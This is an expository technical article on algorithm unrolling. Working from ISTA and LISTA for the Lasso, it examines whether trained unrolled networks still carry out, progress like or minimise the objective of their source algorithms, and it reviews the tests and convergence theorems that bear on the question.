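# Do networks built from optimization algorithms still run those algorithms after training?

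## How an optimization algorithm becomes a neural network

Algorithm unrolling, or deep unfolding, turns an iterative optimization algorithm into a neural network. Such an algorithm approaches the solution of a problem by repeating one small computation, and the designer writes out a fixed number of these iterations as the layers of the network. Training on data then adjusts some of the numbers inside those layers. Gregor and LeCun (2010) introduced the method in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* to save computing time, and engineers have since applied it to medical scans, blurred photographs, speech and radio signals.

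Besides being fast, unrolled networks look easier to interpret than most neural networks. In most networks, a layer is a large table of numbers that came out of training, and nobody can say what each one is for. Each layer of an unrolled network began as a step that a mathematician can explain and often prove things about. But training changes the numbers, so the layer may no longer carry out that step. Researchers therefore have to check each trained network separately to see whether it still does what its source algorithm (the algorithm behind its layers) did.

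### The Lasso and ISTA

Gregor and LeCun started from the Lasso, the problem of fitting data with few non-zero coefficients. Let $y$ be a vector of data and $A$ a matrix, the dictionary, whose columns are the available building blocks. The Lasso asks for the coefficients $x$ that minimize

$$F(x)=\tfrac12\|y-Ax\|_2^2+\lambda\|x\|_1 .$$

The first term is half the squared error of the fit. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, weighted by $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more coefficients to exactly zero. *Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the example of sharpening a low-resolution photograph. There $y$ is the low-resolution image, $x$ describes the sharp image as a sum of standard patterns, and $A$ builds the sharp image from $x$, blurs it and removes pixels. Many sharp images would fit the data equally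 well, and the second term favours one that needs few patterns.

In general no formula gives the minimizer, so one has to iterate. ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, starts from $x_0=0$ and repeats two operations. It takes a gradient step on the squared error,

$$v_k=x_k-\tfrac1L A^\top(Ax_k-y),$$

and then applies soft-thresholding to every entry of the result:

$$x_{k+1}=S_{\lambda/L}(v_k),\qquad S_\theta(v)=\operatorname{sign}(v)\,\max(|v|-\theta,\,0).$$

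Soft-thresholding moves each number towards zero by $\theta$, or sets it to zero if it is already within $\theta$ of zero. With $\theta=0.1$, 0.5 becomes 0.4 and 0.08 becomes 0.

The second operation stands in for a gradient step on the penalty, which has a kink at zero and so no gradient there. It is an instance of a proximal operator, the map that sends a point to the best compromise between staying close to it and making a given function $\varphi$ small:

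$$\operatorname{prox}_\varphi(v)=\arg\min_z\ \tfrac12\|z-v\|_2^2+\varphi(z).$$

When $\varphi(z)=\theta\|z\|_1$, the problem splits into a separate problem for each entry, and the solution is called soft-thresholding. If the best $z$ for an entry is positive, setting the derivative $z-v+\theta$ to zero gives $z=v-\theta$, which is possible only when $v>\theta$. If it is negative, the same calculation gives $z=v+\theta$, which is possible only when $v<-\theta$. When $|v|\le\theta$, neither case is possible, so $z=0$.

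The constant $L$ must be at least the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$, which measures how sharply the squared error can curve. With that choice, the squared error lies everywhere on or below a simple bowl that touches it at the current point:

$$\tfrac12\|y-Ax\|^2\le\tfrac12\|y-Ax_k\|^2+(x-x_k)^\top A^\top(Ax_k-y)+\tfrac L2\|x-x_k\|^2 .$$

Adding $\lambda\|x\|_1$ to both sides gives an upper bound on $F$, and minimizing that bound gives exactly the ISTA iteration. Since the bound equals $F$ at $x_k$ and is at least $F$ elsewhere, $F$ never increases from one iteration to the next, whatever the data. Training can break each of the three conditions this argument relies on: the step and the objective use the same $A$, the step size is $1/L$, and the threshold is $\lambda/L$.

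ISTA can take many iterations even on a small problem, which is why one might want to train it. Suppose the dictionary has two columns of length one with inner product 0.8, the data vector equals the first column, $\lambda=0.2$ and $L=2$. The Lasso solution is $(0.8,\,0)$. ISTA produces $(0.40,\,0.30)$, then $(0.48,\,0.29)$, then $(0.52,\,0.25)$, and the second coefficient reaches zero only in the fifteenth iteration. Convergence is slow because the two columns are similar, so either can account for much of the same data.

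### From ISTA to LISTA

Collecting terms turns an iteration into a single line,

$$x_{k+1}=S_\theta\,(W_1y+W_2x_k),$$

where

$$W_1=\tfrac1L A^\top,\qquad W_2=I-\tfrac1L A^\top A,\qquad \theta=\tfrac{\lambda}{L}.$$

Each ISTA iteration is a linear map followed by a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry, like an ordinary neural network layer. Stacking $K$ copies gives a $K$-layer network that, before any training, computes exactly $K$ iterations of ISTA.

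Gregor and LeCun then trained $W_1$, $W_2$ and $\theta$ instead of computing them from the dictionary. The resulting network is LISTA, or learned ISTA. In their version, all layers share the same matrices (weight tying), so the layer can be repeated any number of times. Many later versions give each layer its own matrices. In both cases, setting the weights with the three formulas above makes LISTA the same as ISTA. Shlezinger and colleagues recommend starting training from those weights.

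Training can move a long way from there. In one of the original experiments the data were image patches of 10 by 10 pixels and the dictionary had 400 columns, so 40,000 entries. $W_1$ and $W_2$ together have 200,000, and nothing ties one matrix to the other, whereas in ISTA $W_2$ is always $I-W_1A$. (Later theorems show that a LISTA network which converges to the right answer has to restore this relation in its deep layers.)

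LISTA needed far fewer iterations than FISTA, a faster relative of ISTA that adds momentum, to reach the same error. Gregor and LeCun measured error as the squared distance between each method's output and the exact Lasso solution. With a 100-column dictionary, the error was 21 after one iteration of FISTA and 1.5 after one iteration of LISTA. FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA, and 35 with the larger dictionary. Seven iterations of LISTA reduced the error to 0.52.

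Gregor and LeCun attributed this to LISTA's narrower task. ISTA works for every possible input, while LISTA only has to work for inputs like those in its training set, here patches of natural photographs. They also warned that nothing guarantees convergence to the true solution if the network runs for more steps than it had in training. This is a sizeable departure from ISTA, for which more steps never hurt. ISTA also takes the dictionary as an input, so a user can swap in another one. A trained LISTA takes only the signal, as *Ada-LISTA* (2020) notes in proposing a network that accepts the dictionary too. The original dictionary is implicit in LISTA's weights, so a new one requires retraining.

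### How much of the algorithm training may change

LISTA is one choice among several, and Shlezinger and colleagues order the choices by how much of the source algorithm they leave in place. The most cautious designers train only the solver's settings, such as its step sizes. Hagiwara, Arai and Takabe (2026), in *Slack-Free Deep-Unfolded Combinatorial Optimization Solver for Inequality Constraints*, did this for the knapsack problem: choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays under a limit. Their source algorithm draws random selections from a distribution that favours valuable items and also depends on a single number $u$, which makes heavy selections more or less likely. After each round of sampling it updates

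$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\eta_t\,(\text{weight limit}-\text{average weight of the samples}).$$

Training sets only the step sizes $\eta_t$, one per iteration. On 500 random problems with 200 items each, the trained solver found the best selection every time within 15 iterations. With the best of eight fixed step sizes, the same update needed about 30 iterations to solve nearly all of the problems, and some runs got stuck. The learned step sizes vary strongly between iterations, but one can still read each one off and say what it does.

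The proof that ISTA never increases $F$ assumes a step no longer than $1/L$, and ordinary training does not enforce that limit. A layer that learns a longer step still performs a gradient step followed by soft-thresholding, but it may increase $F$.

Shlezinger and colleagues place LISTA one level further along, among networks that also learn the parameters of the objective, which in the Lasso are $A$ and $\lambda$. If each layer has its own matrices and threshold, each may in effect be working on a different problem, and training determines the objectives as well as how they are minimized.

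Other designs use neural networks inside the algorithm. Some keep the classical update and add a learned correction. In one method for setting the power of radio transmitters, the network computes the usual value of one variable, then scales and shifts it by amounts that two small neural networks supply. The designs that follow the algorithm least closely replace whole steps with neural networks. DeepSIC, which separates the signals of several users on one radio channel, keeps the classical scheme of improving the estimate of each user's signal with the help of the other estimates, but a small neural network makes each improvement without using a formula for the channel.

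The survey tests all these choices on one problem, splitting a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers into a simple background and a scattering of outliers. Each network had ten layers. The one that trained only the solver's settings had 30 parameters to fit, the one with learned corrections had about 3 million, and the one with whole learned modules had about 10 million. When the designers described the problem accurately, all the networks reached roughly the same error, so 30 parameters were enough. The original algorithm took more than 100,000 iterations to converge. When the description contained errors, the network that learned its objective did clearly best. Its ability to move away from a wrong objective would explain this, but it can also move away from a correct one.

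### Three things a network can be trained to do

How the trained weights behave depends on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Three losses are common for an unrolled Lasso solver with final output $x_K$, and people who write about "training LISTA" do not always say which one they mean.

One possible loss is the distance to the true signal, $\|x_K-x_{\text{true}}\|^2$. This requires knowing the coefficients that produced the data, so researchers usually generate the data themselves. Another is the distance to the solver's answer, $\|x_K-x^\star\|^2$, where $x^\star$ is the minimizer of $F$. Gregor and LeCun used this loss and computed $x^\star$ with coordinate descent, a different algorithm from ISTA. Their loss therefore trains LISTA to match the Lasso solution, but it doesn't use the steps ISTA takes to get there. *Learned Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2017) describes the same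 loss, with ISTA's converged output as an alternative target. It also mentions a version of LISTA trained on a third loss, the objective value $F(x_K)$.

Training on the objective value doesn't require known answers. Hagiwara and colleagues chose it for this reason, since finding exact optima for hard combinatorial problems takes a lot of computation. They trained the step sizes to maximize the average value of the sampled selections, minus a penalty for excess weight. The other two losses need many examples with known answers, which the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes as a drawback of LISTA.

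In the two-column example, the three losses do not all have the same minimizer. The data vector equals the first column, so the true coefficients are $(1,\,0)$. The Lasso solution is $(0.8,\,0)$, because the penalty shrinks nonzero coefficients. A network trained perfectly on the true signal would return $(1,\,0)$, where $F$ is 0.20, compared with a minimum of 0.18. This network would look like a slightly bad Lasso solver when measured by its source algorithm's objective, although it recovers the true coefficients exactly.

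Distance from the solver's answer and the value of the objective $F$ are both lowest at the Lasso solution, but they can rank outputs near it differently. The points $(0.7,\,0.1)$ and $(0.9,\,0.1)$ are equally far from the solution, yet $F$ is 0.006 above its minimum at the first and 0.022 above it at the second. A network can therefore do well by one measure and noticeably worse by the other, so a test of whether it "still solves the Lasso" has to account for which measure it was trained on.

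All three losses, as written, depend directly only on the final output, so the intermediate layers can compute anything that improves it. A designer who wants each layer to improve on the one before can train them in sequence, keeping the earlier layers fixed while each new one learns to reduce the loss at its own output. In the survey's experiment, which trained only the solver's settings, this sequential training followed by a joint adjustment of all layers gave the best results, and training on the final output alone did poorly. However, the joint adjustment also uses a loss on only the final output.

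### The claim of interpretability

Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), in *Algorithm Unrolling*, make the standard case that unrolled networks are interpretable. They argue that passing data through the network is equivalent to running the algorithm for a finite number of iterations, and that the algorithm's parameters become the network's parameters. The trained network can therefore be "naturally interpreted as a parameter optimized algorithm". In their comparison of methods, they rate the interpretability of unrolled networks and classical iterative algorithms as high, and that of generic deep networks as low. Interpretability matters to them because people using systems in medicine and autonomous driving need to know where those systems are likely to fail.

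The claim holds without qualification for the network before training. Whether it holds afterwards depends on what changed. Monga and colleagues acknowledge in a later passage that networks with different parameters in each layer may not fully inherit guarantees such as convergence. In the 2025 survey, which Eldar also co-wrote, Shlezinger and colleagues qualify the claim further. They still call networks with trained step sizes fully interpretable, but they describe the interpretability of networks that learn their objectives, including LISTA, as "structural here rather than global". They also concede that the objectives of the individual layers need have no formal relation to the original one.

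A LISTA layer may not even have its own objective, since that would require the layer to be a gradient step on some function. In ISTA the matrix $W_2$ is symmetric because $A^\top A$ is, but nothing keeps it symmetric when its entries are trained freely. If it becomes asymmetric, the linear part of the layer is not a gradient step with a single step size on any function, because the matrix of second derivatives of a smooth function is always symmetric. Such a layer has the same structure as an ISTA step, but it has no objective to compare with the Lasso's.

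## What would show that a network still runs its algorithm

Whether a LISTA layer that has no objective still runs ISTA depends on what "running" means, and people use the word in three senses.

A network may carry out the algorithm's operations, which for ISTA are a gradient step on the squared error followed by soft-thresholding. It may progress as the algorithm does, with each layer reducing the error left by the one before. Or it may minimize the objective that the algorithm was derived to minimize, which for ISTA is the Lasso objective.

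A network can satisfy one sense and fail another. *LAMA-Net* (2025), a paper on image reconstruction, argues that unrolled networks "only superficially mimic" iterative schemes because they correspond to no specified objective. Such networks keep the form of the operations without their purpose. By contrast, DeepSIC replaces the classical operations with small neural networks, yet its estimates may still improve from round to round. Test-time training layers, which update some of their own weights by gradient steps while they process an input, show another mismatch. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that extra gradient steps lowered the loss those steps minimize but made the model worse at its task.

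### A network with two layers

The smallest useful example has gradient descent as its source algorithm and the objective

$$f(z)=\tfrac12(z-x)^2,$$

where $x$ is the input. The minimum is at $z=x$. With step size 0.5, one iteration is

$$z_{k+1}=z_k-0.5\,(z_k-x)=0.5\,z_k+0.5\,x,$$

which halves the distance to the answer. Starting from 0 with $x=1$, gradient descent reaches 0.5 and then 0.75. Unrolling two iterations and letting training choose the coefficients gives the network

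$$z_1=a\,x,\qquad z_2=b\,z_1+c\,x .$$

Before training, all three coefficients are 0.5. The output is $(ab+c)\,x$, so the squared error of the final output is zero for every input whenever $ab+c=1$. Infinitely many networks, each with different values of $a$, $b$ and $c$, satisfy this equation.

One of them has $a=-1$, $b=2$ and $c=3$. With $x=1$, its first step goes in the wrong direction, from 0 to $-1$, and raises the objective from 0.5 to 2. Its second step reaches the exact answer, 1, where the objective is 0. Applying the second layer once more gives $2\cdot1+3=5$. An error of 0.1 in $z_1$ becomes an error of 0.2 in the output, whereas gradient descent would reduce it to 0.05.

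The second layer moves away from the answer because the answer is not one of its fixed points. A fixed point is a state that a layer leaves unchanged for a given input. For $z=x$ to be a fixed point of layer 2, we need $x=bx+cx$, or $b+c=1$. Zero loss requires $ab+c=1$, and subtracting the first condition from the second gives $b(a-1)=0$. So a network with zero loss has the right fixed point only if $a=1$, in which case layer 1 already outputs the answer, or $b=0$, in which case layer 2 doesn't use layer 1's output.

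Training usually starts from the algorithm's own weights, which here keeps it from reaching $(-1,2,3)$ but doesn't do much to preserve the algorithm. Training in very small steps from $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ ends near $a=b=0.585$ and $c=0.657$. This network looks much more like gradient descent because the objective falls at both layers and errors shrink. But $b+c$ is 1.24, and repeating layer 2 leads to 1.585 instead of 1. The table compares this network with several others for $x=1$.

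| Weights $(a,b,c)$ | Objective at the start and after each layer | Fixed point of layer 2 | An error of 0.1 in $z_1$ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$, gradient descent | 0.5, 0.125, 0.031 | 1 | 0.05 |
| $(-1,\,2,\,3)$ | 0.5, 2, 0 | $-3$ | 0.2 |
| $(0.585,\,0.585,\,0.657)$ | 0.5, 0.086, 0 | 1.585 | 0.059 |
| $(1,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| $(1,\,2,\,-1)$ | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

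All four trained networks have zero loss, so a loss on the final output alone does not favor the algorithm over other ways of producing the same output. *Unrolled Graph Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2025) makes the same point about much larger networks: the training objective guides the final output but does not guarantee that the earlier layers descend.

Training only the step sizes avoids part of the problem. Each layer then computes $z+\eta\,(x-z)$, so $b=1-\eta$ and $c=\eta$, and $b+c=1$ for any step size training produces.

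### Matching parameters

The most direct test is to compare the trained parameters with the values the algorithm prescribes. For LISTA, the three formulas given earlier define these values. If all the parameters match, every theorem about ISTA applies to the network.

Sometimes only a relation between the parameters survives training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* that $W_2=I-W_1A$ holds in the deep layers of a convergent LISTA. In the two-layer example, $A=1$, $W_1=c$ and $W_2=b$, so the relation is again $b+c=1$.

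Weights that nearly match the algorithm's are hard to judge. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 has $b=0.9$ and $c=0.1$. If training changes $c$ to 0.11, repeating the layer leads to 1.1 instead of 1, an error ten times the change in the weight. A clear mismatch may be only a change of scale. The weights $(1,\,0.25,\,0.5)$ differ from the algorithm's, but the network still computes two steps of gradient descent exactly, because layer 1 doubles its result and layer 2 halves it again. Where a neural network has replaced a whole step, there are no prescribed values to compare it with.

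### Descent from layer to layer

To test for layerwise descent, one measures the objective, or the distance to the solution, after every layer. Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023), in *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, show what failure can look like. They unrolled gradient descent on a least-squares problem, let a small neural network choose the direction in each layer, and trained on the final output. On a test problem the estimate wandered about, sometimes in opposite directions, and then jumped close to the answer in the last layer or two. (They also saw the middle layers of LISTA make almost no progress.)

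A network's failure to lower the objective at every layer counts against it only if the source algorithm lowers the objective at every iteration. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that FISTA's objective may rise at some iterations. A change of units can also make a network falsely appear to fail. For example, the network $(1,\,0.25,\,0.5)$ appears to reach the answer in layer 1 and then move away from it.

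A falling objective shows that the network is making progress but not how, since many different algorithms reduce the same objective. It also matters whether the objective falls on each input or only on average. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the hierarchical reasoning model, a network that solves Sudoku puzzles by applying one module repeatedly. Averaged over all test puzzles, the loss fell smoothly with each application. On a single puzzle, it typically stayed flat for many applications before dropping suddenly to zero, or never reached zero. Because the drops came at different times on different puzzles, the average looked like gradual improvement.

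Training can impose descent as a constraint, but the constraint usually holds only with some probability. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) points out that if each layer satisfies it with probability $1-\delta$, the probability that all $K$ layers satisfy it can fall as $(1-\delta)^K$. With $\delta=0.05$ and ten layers, that is about 60%.

### The solution as a fixed point

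ISTA leaves a point unchanged exactly when the point minimizes the Lasso objective. One test is therefore to compute the Lasso solution with a trusted solver, apply the trained layer to it, and measure how far it moves. The training loss also matters, because a layer trained to recover the true signal need not leave the Lasso solution unchanged.

Whether a network appears to run its algorithm can also depend on the test inputs. The training method for the hierarchical reasoning model relied on the assumption that the model would stop changing its internal state once it had found the answer. Ren and Liu found that the model kept its correct answers on puzzles as hard as the training puzzles. But when they gave it nearly finished puzzles, with one row or even one cell missing, it stayed stable on only about 75% of them. In some cases it reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong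 one. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed the problem.

A layer that does nothing passes this test, because every state is then a fixed point. A layer that does change its input may still have a fixed point that is useless in practice. With the weights $(1,\,2,\,-1)$, the second layer returns the exact answer unchanged but doubles any error, so if that layer were repeated, rounding alone would eventually drive the state away from the answer.

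### Recovery from a disturbance or a different start

Gradient descent on $f$ reaches $x$ from any starting point, and if a step is disturbed, later steps correct the error. Adding noise to an intermediate state or changing the starting point tests whether a network can do the same. When Hadou and colleagues disturbed the third step of their unrolled gradient descent, the network ended further from the optimum than it had started. They concede that such disturbances are unlikely in practice, but the failure shows that the later layers had learned to complete one particular path.

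*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls a network path independent if it reaches the same final behaviour from every starting state. The paper's simplest example is $x_{t+1}=(x_t+1)/2$, which is the gradient descent iteration above with input 1. Its counterexample is $x_{t+1}=x_t+1$, whose state always depends on where it began. To measure path independence, the researchers run a network on one input, then run it again on that input from the final state it reached on a different input, and compute the cosine similarity between the two results. A score of 1 means that the two results point in the same direction.

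They then searched for the worst possible starts. A maze-solving network with a score of 0.32 solved 87% of its mazes from the usual start but none from these starts. Another network, with a score of 1.00, still solved all of its mazes from them.

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) tried cruder disturbances on networks that also solve mazes by repeating one block. After 50 iterations, they replaced the internal state with zeros or with the state from a different maze. Networks that received the maze again at every iteration recovered and solved the correct maze. Their training had included continuing from their own unfinished solutions.

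Recovery proves little unless one also checks where the network ends up. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, gives the extreme case of a layer that ignores its input and pulls every state towards one point. Such a layer recovers perfectly but computes nothing useful. Ren and Liu found internal states in the Sudoku model that corresponded to wrong solutions but still drew in nearby states and held them, sometimes permanently. The small network $(0.585,\,0.585,\,0.657)$ has the same defect, since repeating its second layer leads to 1.585 from any starting point.

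A sound algorithm can also fail a test that requires it to settle at the same point from every start. Gradient descent on a function with several valleys ends in different places depending on where it starts. Some path-independent networks never settle, such as one Anil and colleagues found that kept cycling through a set of states and still solved over 99.9% of its mazes.

### Extra iterations

A trained network that has learned a fixed sequence of steps for its original number of layers will usually get worse if it runs for longer, unlike ISTA. *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Gilton, Ongie and Willett, 2021) reports this effect in networks that reconstruct MRI scans. Such networks typically have five to ten iterations, and image quality dropped markedly when they ran for more iterations than in training.

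The test is clearest when all layers share the same weights. If the weights differ, "one more iteration" is ambiguous, so the tester has to choose which layer to repeat.

If extra iterations do not make a network less accurate, that is only weak evidence that it still runs its algorithm. Labovich trained small transformers that apply one block repeatedly, and selected the versions that did best on hard problems after 500 iterations. Some versions that received the problem only at the start did not get worse with extra iterations, but their accuracy never came close to that of versions that received it at every step. The evidence is much stronger if extra iterations let a network solve problems that it could not solve with the original number. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 9 by 9 mazes with at most 30 iterations, and with many more iterations the best ones solved 74% of 201 by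 201 mazes.

Those networks had no source algorithm and learned some repeatable procedure that nobody had written down. Passing this test or the recovery test therefore cannot show that a network runs a particular algorithm.

### Altering the step

If a trained network relies on its algorithmic step to get its result, corrupting that step should make the result worse. One drastic test is to reverse the sign of the gradient. With the sign reversed, gradient descent in the example with $x=1$ would move from 0 to $-0.5$ and then to $-1.25$, away from the answer.

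The conclusions we can draw from changing part of the algorithm depend on whether the network is trained again afterward. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) reports that reversing the sign of the update in a finished model's test-time training layers ruins the model. Liu and colleagues instead trained models from scratch with the reversed sign, and these did about as well as the originals. The damage to a finished model shows that its other weights depend on the original update. This is weak evidence that the network still runs the algorithm, because reversing an important weight matrix in almost any neural network would do similar harm.

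During retraining, the other weights can compensate for a change. If $x$ enters layer 2 of the example with a minus sign, training can make $c$ negative and restore exactly the same network. Hu proves a similar symmetry for one class of test-time training layers, so a changed network that performs as well as the original after retraining may still be doing the same computation.

A more informative test is to make a change whose effect on the algorithm is known. Doubling every threshold in ISTA, with the step size unchanged, makes it solve the Lasso with $2\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$. One can double the thresholds of a trained LISTA and compare its output with that solution. A network that merely breaks fails this test, though it would pass a cruder one that only checked whether the change did damage.

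## Learned sparse coding: when convergence forces the weights back to the algorithm

For LISTA, proofs can partly answer whether a trained network still runs ISTA, which would otherwise have to be tested. Training may set the weights to anything, but if the outputs converge to the right answer as the network gets deeper, the weights in the deep layers must take on some of ISTA's structure. How much depends on whether the right answer is taken to be the true signal or the Lasso solution.

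### Convergence to the true signal

Chen and colleagues studied LISTA networks in which each layer $k$ has its own matrices and threshold. Their theorem concerns data without noise, $y=Ax_{\text{true}}$, and all signals of limited size with at most $s$ nonzero coefficients, where $s$ is at least 2. Suppose that one infinite sequence of layers brings the output to $x_{\text{true}}$ for all these signals, with a speed that does not depend on the signal, and that the matrices $W_2^k$ stay bounded. Then, as $k$ grows,

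$$W_2^k-(I-W_1^kA)\to0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\theta^k\to0 .$$

The proof compares a signal with its double. Deep in the network, a layer's input and output both nearly equal $x_{\text{true}}$. On the nonzero coefficients, soft-thresholding just moves each value towards zero by $\theta$, so on those coefficients

$$(W_2+W_1A-I)\,x_{\text{true}}\approx\theta\,\operatorname{sign}(x_{\text{true}}).$$

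Doubling the signal doubles the left side but leaves the right side unchanged. Both equations can hold only if both sides are close to zero. The threshold therefore vanishes, and so does the matrix on the left, at least for the coefficients in use. Because $s\ge2$, every pair of coefficients occurs together in some signal, so the argument covers every entry of the matrix.

Once the relation holds, a deep layer computes

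$$x_{k+1}=S_\theta\big(x_k+W_1(y-Ax_k)\big).$$

Like ISTA, it corrects the current estimate using the residual $y-Ax_k$, the part of the data that the estimate does not yet explain. But where ISTA multiplies the residual by $A^\top/L$, the network multiplies it by $W_1$, which the theorem does not determine. The correction need not be a gradient step on the squared error, so the theorem recovers only part of ISTA.

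Chen and colleagues checked the theorem on a trained network with 16 layers, 250 measurements and 500 unknowns, about a tenth of them nonzero. The size of $W_2-(I-W_1A)$ and the threshold both fell towards zero in the later layers, although nothing in the training imposed this. When they built the relation $W_2=I-W_1A$ into every layer, which makes a separate $W_2$ unnecessary, the final accuracy stayed the same and the intermediate outputs improved.

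Training the network one layer at a time probably helped. Each of the 16 layers spent a while as the output layer and had to produce the signal itself, which is close to what the theorem assumes.

### Falling thresholds and a path of Lasso problems

ISTA's threshold is $\lambda/L$, so a layer with ISTA's matrices and threshold $\theta^k$ takes an ISTA step on the Lasso with penalty $\lambda_k=L\theta^k$. If the thresholds fall toward zero from layer to layer, each layer takes a step on a Lasso problem with a weaker penalty than the last, and the network does not solve any fixed Lasso problem.

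In the two-column example, where the data vector equals the first column, the Lasso solution is $(1-\lambda,\,0)$. It is $(0.8,\,0)$ at $\lambda=0.2$ and $(0.9,\,0)$ at $\lambda=0.1$, and it approaches the true coefficients $(1,\,0)$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero. A layer near the end of this path fails the fixed-point test for the original problem. For example, a layer with ISTA's matrices, $L=2$ and a threshold of zero moves the $\lambda=0.2$ solution from $(0.8,\,0)$ to $(0.9,\,0.08)$.

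Classical solvers already lowered $\lambda$ in this way, a technique called continuation. ISTA converges faster when $\lambda$ is larger, but to a more biased solution, so it helps to start with a large $\lambda$ and reduce it along the way. Chen and colleagues ran ISTA with a rule that halves $\lambda$ whenever the estimate has nearly stopped moving. Their trained network still converged much faster, which they attribute to its learned matrices. The classical method most similar to a LISTA trained on true signals is therefore continuation with a better matrix, not ISTA on a single Lasso.

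Chen and colleagues also proved that, for sparse enough signals without noise, some choice of weights and thresholds keeps the error after $k$ layers below $sBe^{-ck}$, where $B$ bounds the coefficients and $c$ is a positive constant. This bound shrinks by a constant factor with each layer, which is called linear convergence. ISTA's general guarantee shrinks only like $1/k$. The proof sets each threshold in proportion to the largest error still possible at that layer, so the thresholds fall at the same rate as the error bound.

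"Sparse enough" is a strict condition here, namely

$$s<\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big).$$

The number $\mu$ measures how hard it is to tell the dictionary's columns apart. Each column gets a detector, a vector whose inner product with that column is 1. The detectors are chosen to make their largest inner product with any other column, in absolute value, as small as possible, and $\mu$ is that smallest achievable value. For a 250-by-500 dictionary, $\mu$ is at least about 0.045, because the matrix of inner products between detectors and columns has rank at most 250. The theorem therefore covers signals with at most 11 nonzero coefficients. The signals in the experiment had 50 on average, so the theorem cannot explain why the trained network's error still fell exponentially.

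### Convergence to the Lasso solution

Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, kept $\lambda$ fixed and trained on the Lasso objective $F$. They built Chen and colleagues' relation into their networks and wrote each layer as

$$x_{k+1}=S_{\beta\lambda}\big(x_k-\alpha W^\top(Ax_k-y)\big),$$

with a matrix $W$ and two positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Setting $W=A$ and $\alpha=\beta=1/L$ gives ISTA.

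Their theorem assumes that the dictionary's columns have length one and that no two are duplicates. It also assumes that the parameters settle down as depth grows, and that the outputs converge to Lasso solutions uniformly over all data vectors of a certain scale (those whose largest inner product with a column is 1 in absolute value). Then the limiting parameters satisfy

$$\alpha W=\beta A .$$

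With this substitution, the layer takes a gradient step of size $\beta$ on the squared error and then soft-thresholds at $\beta\lambda$, which is ISTA with a learned step size. A network that converges to Lasso solutions must therefore step in the gradient direction, which convergence to the true signal did not require.

Deep in the network, a layer's input and output both approach the Lasso solution, so every Lasso solution must be a fixed point of the limiting layer. The rest of the proof must show that only an ISTA step has this property.

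For this one needs the Lasso's optimality conditions. A vector $x$ minimizes $F$ exactly when every column $a_j$ of the dictionary satisfies

$$a_j^\top(y-Ax)=\lambda\operatorname{sign}(x_j)\ \text{ if }x_j\neq0,\qquad |a_j^\top(y-Ax)|\le\lambda\ \text{ if }x_j=0 .$$

Now suppose the data vector is $y=a_j+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small vector orthogonal to $a_j$. The Lasso solution has $1-\lambda$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The residual is then $\lambda a_j+\varepsilon$, and its inner product with $a_j$ is $\lambda$, as required. Its inner product with any other column is at most $\lambda c+\|\varepsilon\|$, where $c$ is the largest absolute inner product between $a_j$ and another column. This bound is below $\lambda$ when $\|\varepsilon\|<\lambda(1-c)$.

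Apply the layer to this solution. Entry $j$ comes out unchanged only if the correction exactly cancels the threshold:

$$\alpha\,w_j^\top(\lambda a_j+\varepsilon)=\beta\lambda .$$

Since $a_j^\top(\lambda a_j+\varepsilon)=\lambda$, one can rewrite the right side and collect terms:

$$(\alpha w_j-\beta a_j)^\top(\lambda a_j+\varepsilon)=0 .$$

With $\varepsilon=0$, this shows that $\alpha w_j-\beta a_j$ is orthogonal to $a_j$. It is then orthogonal to every small $\varepsilon$, and therefore to every direction orthogonal to $a_j$. Only the zero vector is orthogonal to every vector, so $\alpha w_j=\beta a_j$. The same argument works for each column.

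Data vectors this close to a single column are rare. In the two-column example with $\lambda=0.2$, $\varepsilon$ has to be shorter than 0.04. But the same cancellation must hold for every input whose solution uses column $j$. If the residuals of those inputs point in enough different directions, the same conclusion follows, so a training set without vectors this close to a column can still determine the weights.

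Ablin and colleagues trained a 40-layer network on a problem with 10 measurements and 20 unknowns. In the deep layers, $\alpha W/\beta$ approached $A$, as the theorem predicts. This evidence is weaker if training starts from ISTA's weights, as is common. Deep layers have little error left to correct, so training might barely move their weights from that starting point.

### Training only the step sizes

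If the deep layers end up as ISTA with learned step sizes, one can train only the step sizes. Ablin and colleagues call this network SLISTA. With 16 layers on a 250-by-500 problem, it has 16 trainable parameters, compared with about 6 million for a LISTA network with separate matrices in each layer.

Training can improve on ISTA's step because $1/L$ can be smaller than necessary. The constant $L$ is the largest value of $\|Az\|^2$ over all unit vectors $z$, so it accounts for the worst possible direction. If the current and next estimates both use only columns in a set $S$, directions outside $S$ don't matter, and one can replace $L$ by $L_S$, the largest eigenvalue of $A_S^\top A_S$, where $A_S$ contains only those columns. $L_S$ is never larger than $L$, and by the same upper-bound argument as for ISTA, a step of $1/L_S$ cannot increase $F$.

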